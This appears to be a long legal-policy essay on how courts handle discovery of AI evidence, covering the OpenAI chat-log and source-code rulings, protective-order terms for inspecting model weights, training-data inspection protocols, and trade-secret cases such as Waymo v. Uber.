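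An expert would learn even less from reading a trillion weights than from reading source code, so the argument for letting the expert run tests is stronger for AI models. But *Pickett* doesn't support giving the expert a copy to take away, because even the defence's proposal kept the code on the company's computer.

Other courts may not follow the New Jersey decision. Eighteen courts had already refused independent review of TrueAllele's code, and the New Jersey court said its state errs on the side of disclosure. The court also relied partly on errors found in other DNA programs, including STRmix. STRmix (2021) replied that briefs supporting the ruling contained incorrect information about its software. A company suing for damages can't invoke a criminal defendant's constitutional right to present a complete defence.

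### The 20 million chat logs

The copyright cases against OpenAI have produced the clearest ruling so far on safeguards for large amounts of sensitive AI evidence. The plaintiffs first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In October 2025, OpenAI offered instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

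Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in the sample. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), saying the news organisations had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's outputs. That would leave fewer than 2,000 related conversations.

Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He agreed that the unrelated conversations could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Fair use permits some copying without a licence, depending partly on how the copying affects the market for the original. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that a broad sample of conversations could show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' work even when it doesn't reproduce their work.

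Stein found that the much smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and the existing protective order were sufficient privacy safeguards. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, but he pointed out that ChatGPT users had given their words to the company voluntarily. He also held that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

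In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. The two orders cover up to 108 million logs, close to the 120 million that OpenAI originally resisted producing.

The same safeguards would be much less effective for model weights. A small random sample of the weights would be useless for testing a model, and removing names would not make the weights safe to share. The protective order and the inspection setup would therefore have to provide nearly all the protection.

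The ruling also weakens developers' common offer to run the tests themselves and report the results. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that an opponent can object that it cannot check whether the results are complete or try other hypotheses. De facto white-box access largely answers that objection, because the opponent's expert writes the tests.

### The refusal of OpenAI's source code

On 22 January 2026, less than three weeks after the ruling on the logs, OpenAI won a dispute over its source code. X and xAI claim that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone unlawfully shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok. They sought the code as evidence that Apple could have integrated Grok or several chatbots at once.

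Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused to order production of the code under Rule 26, on grounds of both relevance and proportionality. The code wasn't relevant, because the case was about whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok and conspired to create a monopoly. Even if the code had been relevant, producing it would have been disproportionate. Before asking for such sensitive material, a party must show that it has tried to get the information it needs without it, and X and xAI hadn't shown this.

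OpenAI had also made the code less necessary by producing technical documents on the relevant interfaces and offering to agree either that nobody would use the code as evidence or that nobody would argue that the code made integration infeasible. A developer facing a request for weights could likewise concede the fact that the inspection is meant to prove. The court's May order dealt with messages, contracts and other documents and didn't reopen the question of source code.

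Ray insisted on trying less sensitive sources first, which seems to conflict with Stein's refusal to require the least burdensome method. But the judges sit in different courts, neither is bound by the other's ruling, and they were considering different kinds of evidence. The chat logs recorded the behaviour in dispute, while the source code was at best background to an argument about contracts. If a dispute is about what a model contains, a request for access to its internals may be easier to justify than xAI's request for code.

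### How close courts have come to the weights

Three general web searches of court documents and legal commentary found no order compelling a developer to deliver frontier weights or let an opponent inspect them. The searches didn't cover docket databases or specialist news archives, and parties can agree on inspection terms under seal, so such an order may exist.

The only order found that mentions weights was made against a copyright owner, at an AI company's request. In June 2026, a federal court in California considered Midjourney's request for evidence about Disney's own use of AI. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, reports that the studios had to produce documents "sufficient to show" their development or training of image and video tools that were intended for consumers and featured the disputed works, "including training datasets, datasources,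 or model weights". "Sufficient to show" normally lets the producing party choose which documents to use to establish the facts, so a description of the models would probably be enough, although Midjourney could argue that the wording covers the weights themselves.

In a suit brought by music publishers against Anthropic, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) held that certain unreleased Claude prototypes, and versions in development that Anthropic trains on the publishers' lyrics, were relevant under Rule 26. This matters for security because unreleased models can be a developer's most valuable ones. But the ruling only defined which versions counted as "Claude" for discovery and did not order an inspection. In a May 2025 order in the same dispute, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*, the court required a sample of 5 million prompts with the model's answers.

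Courts have gone further with training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the parties agreed to inspection in a secure room, on a computer with no access to the internet or other networks, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The New York Times and other publishers agreed on their own terms with OpenAI and Microsoft in *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* notes that most such protocols copy the rules for reviewing source code.

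A judge asked to order a model inspection would probably start from those protocols. They would need some changes, because an ordinary isolated computer can search text but can't run a one-terabyte model.

An inspection order would also have to cover the inspector's prompts. In the Midjourney case, the court held that prompts Disney's lawyers had tried but left out of the complaint were protected work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit that the other side normally can't demand. It added that nothing prevented Midjourney from investigating the prompts it had received. In a supervised inspection, the developer's own logs could reveal the inspecting party's legal strategy unless the order specifies who may read them.

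### English and European courts

English courts also tie disclosure to the issues in a case. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial disputes, a party that wants more than the basic documents must show that its request is reasonable and proportionate. Judges protect technical secrets with confidentiality rings, which are lists of the people allowed to see particular evidence. In *OnePlus v Mitsubishi* (2020), the Court of Appeal said it would be exceptionally rare to bar all of a party's employees from seeing documents that are important at trial.

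Many continental European courts have no equivalent of broad US discovery. In intellectual property cases, the EU's 2004 Enforcement Directive lets a judge order a party to produce specified evidence if its opponent has presented reasonably available evidence to support its claim. German courts sometimes send a neutral expert to inspect a product or program. The claimant's lawyers may attend under a duty of secrecy, but the claimant stays out until the court decides which parts of the expert's report to release. This procedure could suit model weights because the claimant's own staff wouldn't need access.

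Article 9 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive forbids people involved in a case from using or disclosing trade secrets that the court has identified as confidential, even after the case ends. The court may limit who sees documents or attends hearings, but it must give access to at least one individual from each party and to the parties' lawyers. The article applies to lawsuits over the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of trade secrets, so it doesn't automatically cover a copyright or injury claim. Germany extended similar protection to civil cases generally in 2025. Article 9 sets no standard for storing the evidence.

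Injured users will have another route under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A developer that considers disclosure too dangerous could therefore withhold its weights and accept a weaker position in the lawsuit.

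### A sequence for the judge

A judge can limit the exposure of weights by moving to a deeper form of evidence only when the evidence so far leaves a relevant question unanswered. The judge should first order the developer to preserve the disputed version of the model, because it may be needed later. Storing that version on the developer's own secure systems gives no outsider access to it.

Suppose parents claim that a chatbot gave their child dangerous advice even though it had recognised that the user was a child. The stages might be:

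1. **Documents.** The developer produces its safety tests, design decisions and records of similar complaints. These may already show that it knew about the problem.
2. **Testimony.** An engineer explains under oath how the system estimated users' ages and what was supposed to happen next. The developer may concede the point here, which would make further access unnecessary.
3. **Outputs.** The parents' expert studies the child's conversations and a sample of similar ones, with other users' identifying details removed.
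4. **Supervised tests.** If the developer says the answer was a freak result, the expert reruns the conversation on the preserved version. If that version gives the dangerous answer once in 200 attempts on average, 500 runs have a 92% chance of producing it at least once.
5. **Internals.** If the parties still dispute whether the model had recognised the user as a child, the expert can check whether its activations contain a signal for age.

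The judge can skip stages. If a developer has lost the relevant documents, the expert may need to start testing sooner. If the dispute is whether a developer built one model from another's weights, the judge may have to go almost straight to the last stage and order a comparison of the two sets of weights, though neither side needs a copy of the other's file for that.

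## What a protective order must say when the evidence is model weights

Once a judge decides that an expert may examine a model's internals, a protective order sets the conditions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose district includes the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, offers parties a template, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*. The template effectively controls what honest people do with documents and source code. However, it contains very little on keeping out a capable intruder, and several of its clauses work badly when the evidence is a file of a trillion numbers.

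### Which secrecy tier covers weights

The template has three tiers of secrecy, mainly to stop an opponent from using evidence for business purposes. "Confidential" is the lowest. "Highly confidential – attorneys' eyes only" covers material whose disclosure would risk serious harm that milder measures could not avoid, and it excludes most of the opponent's own employees. An optional tier for source code adds an isolated computer and limits on printing.

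Weights clearly qualify for the middle tier, but it is uncertain whether they count as source code. The template defines source code as computer code, formulas, specifications and schematics that define or describe software in detail. A developer can argue that weights define what a model does, and an opponent can answer that they are just numbers produced by training.

The definition matters because the receiving side may keep attorneys'-eyes-only material on its own premises. It must store the material "in a secure manner" that limits access to authorised people. The template doesn't explain what that requires, though a footnote suggests that password protection may sometimes be appropriate. A developer that lost the argument over the definition could have its weights stored on a law firm's server. The order should therefore give weights, checkpoints, activations and gradients their own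 tier.

Courts already set separate rules for other unusual evidence. In the authors' cases against OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) left training data to a separate protocol that would override the general order. The news publishers' cases put source code under its own order, according to the same court's *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025).

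Protection under the template can also lapse by accident. If an opponent challenges a secrecy label and the two sides can't agree, the developer has at most 21 days from the challenge to ask the court to keep it. Missing the deadline automatically waives the label. This is a reasonable check on companies that label everything secret, and the parties in the OpenAI cases were still arguing about OpenAI's use of the attorneys'-eyes-only label in July 2025 (Magistrate Judge Wang, 2025, *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*). But when the evidence is model weights, losing protection is too severe a consequence for a missed deadline.

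If the court refuses to seal a filing, the template may let the receiving party file the material publicly. An order for weights should bar anyone from filing them, even under seal, since a hash is enough to identify them.

### The isolated computer

The template puts source code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or other computers. This protection against remote theft is the template's best defence against an outsider. But the template doesn't require anyone to encrypt the drive, check the machine for malicious software or control who has keys to the room. The default location is an office of the developer's lawyers, so following the clause literally would move the weights from a guarded data centre to a law firm.

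An ordinary isolated computer also can't run a frontier model at a useful speed. A laptop with 64 GB of memory can hold about 6% of a 1 TB model, so it would have to reread the file from its drive for every token. At 5 GB per second, each token would take 200 seconds, and a 500-token answer would take more than a day. Models that use only part of their weights for each token would run faster, but still too slowly for an inspector who needs thousands of answers.

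The proposed order in the authors' cases has a more useful rule, requiring hardware "commensurate with" the computers the developer normally uses to work with its source code. For weights, this would mean a server with accelerators, or several servers connected only to one another.

### Copying and printing

Inspectors may not copy or transfer any source code onto a recordable device. The developer may watch them, but only to check for unauthorised recording, copying or transmission. These rules deter an inspector from using a flash drive, but an observer sees only a person typing and won't detect a program that copies data in the background.

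The ban also needs exceptions for weights, because running a model copies its weights from storage into the accelerators' memory, and fine-tuning can create a new weight file as large as the original. The order should list the copies that inspectors may make and require that they stay on the inspection machines.

The template lets inspectors ask for paper copies of "limited portions" of source code for court papers, but sets no maximum number of pages. The proposed order in the authors' cases allows no more than 50 consecutive pages. If the parties instead agreed on a total of 500 pages, those pages would hold 1.5 MB, at about 3,000 characters per page and one byte per character. That is 0.00015% of a 1 TB weight file. Printing the whole file would take about 333 million pages.

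Page limits therefore protect weights very well, but they also make printed weights useless as evidence, because an expert can't run a model from 500 pages of numbers or learn much by reading them. Paper is useful for results, such as the correlation between two models or the probability of each word in a disputed passage. Page limits protect know-how much less, because a valuable training method may fit on a single page.

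### Experts and visitor records

Before an expert sees highly confidential material, the template requires the other side to disclose the expert's name, employer, and résumé, along with any paid work and testimony from the past five years. The developer has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches a judge, the developer must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need to use that expert.

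The conflict-of-interest clause can exclude a party's chosen expert. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2025), a magistrate judge barred the artists who brought the case from showing highly confidential material to their expert, Ben Zhao, and the district judge left that ruling in place.

The template doesn't require disclosure of how well an expert protects their laptop and accounts. But when an expert is disputed, the party asking a judge to allow them must suggest ways to reduce the risk, so the judge could make security a condition. The number of experts can also understate how many people are involved. The proposed order in the authors' cases allows three outside experts, but its rules on printouts count an expert and all their supporting staff as one.

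The receiving party must record who has inspected the source code, which helps to narrow down the suspects after a leak. For weights, this record leaves out the most important facts, which are what programs the inspectors ran and how much data left the machine. Another weakness is that the people under suspicion keep the record.

### Breaches and sanctions

A party that learns it has disclosed protected material without authority must immediately tell the owner and try to retrieve every copy. It must also tell the recipients about the order and ask them to sign it. These steps make sense for a misdirected email but don't help against a thief. The clause may not apply to a break-in, because it covers material that the party "has disclosed".

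Experts and most other recipients of the material sign an undertaking that exposes them to punishment for contempt of court, even after the case ends. Court staff don't have to sign. The threat of contempt strongly deters lawyers and experts whose careers depend on the courts, but the court can punish someone only if it knows who took the weights.

### How OpenAI let outsiders search its training data

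OpenAI's 2024 inspection protocol for the authors' lawsuits closely followed the source-code rules. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that the isolated computer was at OpenAI's San Francisco office. The authors' representatives had to show identification and sign a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log. They could take notes but not copy training data into them. Futurism reports that they couldn't bring in outside electronics and that OpenAI had never before let outsiders view its training data.

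The news publishers agreed to a protocol on 4 October 2024. In a joint letter to the judge with The New York Times and Daily News on 1 November, OpenAI said the data amounted to several hundred terabytes. It said it had therefore built a large storage system and a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), protected by firewalls and a private network. An inspection of weights would need similarly specialised equipment, so "isolated" would have to mean a closed system rather than a single computer.

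The publishers complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in their first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches while they were running. They had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of their works, but didn't know how many more there were to find. OpenAI blamed badly written searches for overloading the system. It said it had installed hundreds of tools, and that the publishers had also asked for hundreds of irrelevant ones, including some that didn't exist.

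These disputes would be more serious in an inspection of weights, because each tool the inspectors request is a program that runs beside the weights. Someone has to check that the tool can't leak the weights, and that check needs a deadline so that it can't be used to delay the inspectors.

### The erased search data

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' search data from one of the two virtual machines the company had provided. The publishers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence* (2024). The publishers' own lawyers described the deletion as accidental.

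eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the publishers had to redo weeks of work at significant cost. OpenAI replied that they had requested the configuration change that caused the problem, that it affected only a drive for temporary storage, and that no files had been lost.

Keeping weights in the developer's custody is the best protection against theft, but it also lets the developer's administrators delete the inspectors' results, read their work or change the model. The erasure shows that they can do damage even without bad intent. An inspection order should require regular backups of the inspectors' results and notice before any change to the machines. The backups can stay at the site, encrypted, with a neutral person holding the key. They should exclude weight files so that they don't become another copy of the weights to steal.

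### Later protocols

The news publishers' later protocol with OpenAI and Microsoft, the *Stipulation and Order re*, followed in March 2025, four months after the erasure.

Anthropic agreed to similar terms with a group of authors in February 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) specifies the inspection computer's Python version and four packages for analysing data and text. Inspectors can request more tools five days in advance. Visitors sign in and out each day with photo ID, and Anthropic may watch them only from outside the room.

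Inspectors can take notes on a computer that Anthropic provides and copy them onto a device at the end of each day, under supervision. Anthropic's lawyers shouldn't read the notes. An inspection of weights needs the same protection for the inspectors' prompts and test programs.

The weak point for weights would be the "Print Request" folder, which, despite its name, is used to request electronic copies. Inspectors put material in the folder and may use a script to select what goes in. Anthropic then has five business days to deliver the material or object that the request is excessive, unjustified or for an improper purpose. The protocol allows "reasonable portions" and sets no limit in bytes. A reviewer can recognise a suspiciously long extract from a book, but would struggle to tell whether a large table of numbers contains activations that someone could use to rebuild part of the model.

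In *Tremblay*, book authors' case against OpenAI, the court directly addressed the risk of intruders. In January 2025, it ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete dataset called English Colang, which was apparently hard to navigate under the inspection rules, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (2025). OpenAI had warned that this would put the data on a less secure system. In response, the court ordered the parties to file an updated security protocol to protect the data from cyber breaches, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains. The protocol was to be filed under seal, so other judges can't readily copy it.

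### Keeping evidence out of AI tools

Lawyers now use AI tools to search and summarise evidence, and judges have begun to restrict what lawyers may upload. A federal court in Minnesota took the strictest approach in July 2025, barring confidential material from generative AI platforms such as ChatGPT with no exception for secure business versions, according to Fredrikson. Orders in two criminal cases in Washington state that year barred any AI tool if someone who hasn't agreed to follow the order retains rights to the data, according to Bush's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language*.

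Orders in 2026 mostly distinguish public tools from private ones. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado magistrate judge allowed AI tools that meet certain confidentiality conditions, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026). Among other things, the provider's contract must let the user delete confidential information on request. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* reports that the judge acknowledged this rules out most free or cheap tools and could disadvantage people without lawyers. A Nevada order of April 2026 also permits only secure, private tools that don't train on the evidence, according to EDRM's *A.I. Protective Orders Are Becoming Routine*.

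According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*, a Kansas court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* barred parties from uploading any document produced in discovery to public AI tools. The court's earlier order required that confidential information used to train an AI tool be destroyed once the case ends, according to the New York Law Journal (2026). That may be impossible in practice without discarding the trained model, so preventing the upload is much safer.

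If an expert uses an AI coding assistant to write test programs, the assistant could send source code or notes about a training method to the company that runs it, which may be the developer's direct competitor. This is a greater danger than someone pasting a terabyte of weights into a chatbot, which is unlikely.

A broad ban could also cover the model under inspection, because that model is itself an AI tool. For example, a clause like Minnesota's could forbid an expert from rerunning a child's confidential conversation on a preserved version of ChatGPT. The order should exempt the inspected model when it runs on the inspection machines.

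### Persuading a judge to change the template

A developer that wants special terms has to show why the usual ones aren't enough. In *Litton v. Roblox* (May 2026), the defendants asked a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California to add terms on AI tools to a model protective order. He refused because his own standing order already covered AI tools and the defendants hadn't overcome the presumption that the model protective order is reasonable, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026). EDRM's *Unicorn Rejects A.I. Protective Confidentiality Order* (2026) notes that they can ask again in the second phase of discovery if they show good cause.

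A developer has a better argument when the evidence is weights, because it can show that the template doesn't clearly cover them, could result in them being sent to a law office, and provides a computer that can't run them. A judge can fix these specific defects, and *Tremblay* suggests that a judge will consider a specific security concern even while ordering disclosure.

### Clauses for an order to inspect weights

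The following draft assumes that an expert needs white-box access to a 1 TB model at the developer's site. The time limits and amounts of data are examples for the parties to adjust.

1. The weights stay in the developer's custody at a named site. Nobody may copy them out of the inspection system or file them with the court. Their protected status does not lapse because a party misses a deadline.
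2. The order lists the inspection machines and the speed at which they must run the model. The machines have no connection to the internet or to the developer's other systems. A neutral technical expert records the hash of the weight file before and after the inspection.
3. Inspectors run only code that the neutral expert has approved. The expert has two working days to decide, considers only whether the code could expose the weights or damage the system, and doesn't reveal the tests to the developer.
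4. No more than 50 MB of results may leave the system per day, and no more than 1 GB in total. Results may not contain weights, or activations or gradients in bulk. The judge can raise the limits for a stated test.
5. The neutral expert keeps a log of who enters, which programs run and how much data leaves. Neither side can alter the log, and the developer can't read the inspectors' prompts.
6. The developer gives two working days' notice before changing the machines, except in an emergency. The neutral expert keeps a daily encrypted backup of the inspectors' results at the site.
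7. Anyone who suspects unauthorised access reports it to both sides and the court within 24 hours, even if nobody knows yet whether data has left. The neutral expert may pause the inspection for up to three days, and only the judge can extend the pause.
8. Everyone who handles the weights or the results meets a security standard named in the order and suited to what they can reach. An outside assessor checks this before the inspection starts and reports to the judge. The standard also applies to the developer's lawyers and vendors.
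9. Nobody puts protected material into an AI tool other than the inspected model, unless the neutral expert has approved the tool.

The total limit of 1 GB is 0.1% of the weight file. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could compress the weights tenfold, in which case 1 GB would hold about 1% of them. But 1 GB would also hold hundreds of thousands of pages of text, far more than an expert report needs. A size limit therefore does little to protect know-how, and the neutral expert also has to check what the results contain.

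The developer will probably object to the cost of the neutral expert, and the inspectors will probably object to waiting for code approval. The judge can divide the cost according to each side's resources, and the two-day deadline limits the wait. The security standard is harder to settle because most judges can't tell whether a proposed standard is adequate or designed to exclude the other side's expert. The outside assessor should advise the judge on the standard before the parties choose their experts, so that neither side can tailor it to a particular expert.

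## When the inspecting party is a competitor

Limits on copying and outgoing data can keep a weight file inside the building, but they don't stop an expert from remembering what they saw. This matters most when the expert works for a competitor. A thief usually wants the whole file, but a rival developer can profit from a single fact, such as the share of code in the training data. The expert could use that fact months later without meaning to.

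A competitor may also sue partly to obtain a rival's information. Daily Journal's *Do you have to disclose trade secrets to protect them* explains that a company could bring a meritless case and use discovery to search for it. Motives are hard to prove and often mixed, so courts mostly rely on rules that limit what a suit can reveal, whatever its purpose.

### Naming the secret first

A company that sues under California's trade secrets act must identify the secret "with reasonable particularity" before it starts discovery relating to that secret, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*. This makes it harder for the company to inspect its rival's design and then claim whatever it finds there as its own. The judge can also use the description to determine which parts of the rival's work are relevant.

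The rule can stop an inspection before it starts. In *Perlan Therapeutics, Inc. v. Superior Court* (Ikola, 2009), a California appeal court left in place an order barring a drug developer from discovery about its claimed secrets because the developer had described them too loosely. An AI developer that claimed "efficient training methods" would probably fail in the same way. It could instead specify the exact mix of code, mathematics and web text it used in the last tenth of training. An expert could then look for that mix in the rival's records and ignore everything else.

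Federal trade secret law doesn't require a plaintiff to describe its secrets in detail before discovery. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this rule in August 2025 in a dispute between two DNA-sequencing companies. District Judge William Alsup had struck out nine of the plaintiff's 11 claimed secrets for lack of detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Went Too Far Striking Trade Secrets Claims, 9th Cir. Says* (2025). The Ninth Circuit reversed him because the federal act has no such requirement, as King & Spalding's *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc* (2025) explains. The ruling makes an exploratory suit easier to start. Judges still control the timing of discovery, so a developer that receives a request to open its model should ask the judge to require a specific list of the claimed secrets first.

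### Who may look, and what they may do afterwards

A company's own lawyers know the case well, but some also advise on its products. American courts therefore ask whether a lawyer takes part in "competitive decision-making", a test from *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984). The term covers advice on decisions, such as pricing or product design, that a client makes in light of similar information about a competitor. The test depends on the lawyer's actual work, so a court shouldn't exclude someone merely for being an employee. A lawyer who only handles lawsuits would probably pass, but one who also advises on which training data to buy would probably fail, because they would have to ignore what they knew about the rival's data each time they gave advice.

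A court can bar a lawyer from seeing a competitor's trade secrets even if the lawyer is honest. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld such an order against a company's in-house lawyer. He advised the company on many matters, and the court was concerned that he might disclose the secrets inadvertently.

Courts can also restrict the patent work that lawyers do after seeing a rival's secrets. An applicant can amend a pending patent application and keep its original filing date if the original text supports the change. A lawyer who has seen a rival's secret design could reword a client's application to cover it, and the client could then sue the rival for infringement. The Northern District of California's template for protective orders includes an optional ban on related patent work that lasts until two years after the case ends. Under *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010),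 a party seeking such a ban must show that its length and scope reasonably reflect the risk.

For AI models, a ban on consulting would often be more useful, because developers keep many training methods secret instead of patenting them. The template already excludes experts who work for a competitor or expect to, and a footnote suggests that some experts may need limits on other work during the case. A judge could extend those limits for a year afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. If that continues, a secret method that halves the computing power needed gives its owner a lead of roughly eight months, so a one-year ban would outlast it. A longer ban would protect methods that give a longer lead, but fewer experts would accept it.

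A judge can also put a neutral person between the two companies. A special master, often a retired judge or senior lawyer, manages part of a case for the court. A court-appointed expert gives evidence, and both sides can question them. In *In Re: Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation*, a case about slowed-down iPhones, a special master let Apple's outside experts test copies of devices belonging to ten of more than 90 plaintiffs and told the parties to negotiate the testing protocol. District Judge Edward Davila (2019) refused to change that order. A master with legal training can manage such a negotiation, but would need technical help to judge whether a test program could leak a model's weights.

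### Waymo v. Uber

The fullest example of a competitor's inspection is *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, a 2017 case about self-driving cars. District Judge William Alsup (2017) found compelling evidence that Anthony Levandowski had taken more than 14,000 confidential files before he left Waymo, then part of Google. The files totaled 9.7 GB, including 2 GB about LiDAR, a sensor that maps a car's surroundings with lasers. Levandowski had connected a portable storage device to his laptop for about eight hours, then wiped the laptop. Uber bought his new company in August 2016 for about $680 million.

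Waymo sued in February 2017, after a supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee drawings of an Uber circuit board. The court let Waymo inspect Uber's LiDAR devices early in the case, obtain documents, and question engineers under oath. The results helped both sides. Waymo's expert had predicted, mainly from the drawings, that Uber's sensor sent and received light through a single lens, as Waymo's patents described. It didn't, and Judge Alsup found the patent claims too weak to justify any relief. But the sensor did share a specific design choice with Waymo's, which Uber could not credibly explain.

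Waymo claimed 121 trade secrets. Alsup wrote that some were general engineering principles and that one was "nothing more than Optics 101". He thought Waymo had worded that claim broadly in case discovery showed that Uber's design differed from its own. Early identification of secrets is supposed to prevent this tactic, so a judge needs to check each item on the list as well as when the list was submitted. Alsup cited Waymo's overreaching when he refused to stop Uber from using the claimed secrets.

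His order of May 2017 nevertheless gave Waymo wide access. Its lawyers and one expert could inspect all of Uber's ongoing LiDAR work, including schematics, source code, notes and emails, even if the work had never led to a prototype. The order didn't limit them to the secrets Waymo claimed, so Uber's main protections were the existing protective order and the small number of people involved. The equivalent for an AI developer would be letting one expert examine every current training project, which would reveal far more know-how than most disputes require.

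Alsup also made Uber keep Levandowski away from LiDAR work and account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of the files. A special master was to check Uber's compliance by visiting its premises and monitoring communications. A master could similarly check that an expert who inspects a model for a rival stays away from the rival's own model development.

The worst disputes over access were about people and documents. Levandowski invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and Uber claimed legal privilege over much of the evidence, including a report on his files that it had commissioned before the purchase. In September 2017, an appeal court refused to keep the report from Waymo. Keyword searches of Uber's servers found none of the files, but Alsup pointed out that Levandowski could have consulted them on his own devices. In November 2017, federal prosecutors told Alsup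 about a letter in which a former Uber security employee alleged that the company used disappearing messages. The special master concluded that Uber should have handed over the letter, and Alsup postponed the trial.

By then, Waymo had cut its list to nine secrets. Alsup removed number 96 in *Waymo v Uber Order re MSJ on trade secrets*, which left eight. The trial began in February 2018, but the companies settled within a week, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used the secrets. Waymo received about 0.34% of Uber's shares, worth roughly $245 million, and Uber agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software.

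### Tesla, Xpeng and WeRide

In 2019, Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, an engineer who had left for XMotors, the American arm of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Cao admitted copying source code for Tesla's driver-assistance software to his personal cloud account, but denied stealing it. Although neither Xpeng nor XMotors was a defendant, Tesla demanded evidence from XMotors, including its source code. XMotors said it had already cooperated and accused Tesla of using the case to bully a smaller rival.

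Federal Rule 45 gives companies outside a lawsuit some extra protection. A judge can cancel a demand for a trade secret unless the party seeking it shows a substantial need that it can't otherwise meet without undue hardship. It is unclear how much of XMotors' code Tesla's experts were allowed to see. Tesla settled with Cao in 2021. An AI developer could likewise receive a demand for its code or training records just because it hired someone whom a competitor is suing.

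In *WeRide v. Huang*, the self-driving company WeRide accused two former employees and a rival, AllRide, of taking its source code. The obvious test would have been to compare the two companies' code, but the case ended in a ruling about missing evidence. Even after an injunction in 2019, AllRide's email system kept automatically deleting old messages. The company also wiped laptops and moved its staff to an app with disappearing messages. In April 2020, Judge Davila imposed terminating sanctions, so the defendants lost the right to contest liability. A developer that deletes a disputed model could therefore lose a case it might have won if the model had been inspected.

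### Trade secret suits against OpenAI

xAI's suit against OpenAI doesn't appear to have reached any technical material. xAI claimed that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, to OpenAI, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. District Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. She dismissed the revised version on 15 June and said another attempt would be "futile", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* reports.

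Lin ruled on xAI's allegations, not on the contents of OpenAI's code or models. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* adds that asking job candidates about their past work was not enough. Dismissal at this stage protects a developer well because its opponent can't inspect anything further. But a motion to dismiss doesn't automatically pause discovery in federal court, so a developer may also need to ask the court to pause it.

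In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Davila granted part of Apple's request for early discovery on 13 October. The defendants had to hand over forensic images (complete copies of a device's storage) that they had already collected, guides for interviewing Apple staff, technical presentations that referred to Apple's technology, and messages between Liu and a colleague.

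Davila refused early access to all of OpenAI's research documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He left those requests to ordinary discovery, so Apple may still get some of the documents. He also postponed requests based on the phrase "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous as currently defined". OpenAI's side had argued that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files, which Davila found "not entirely frivolous", but he noted that Apple had already supplied a preliminary list of its secrets. The list helped Apple even though federal law didn't require it before discovery.

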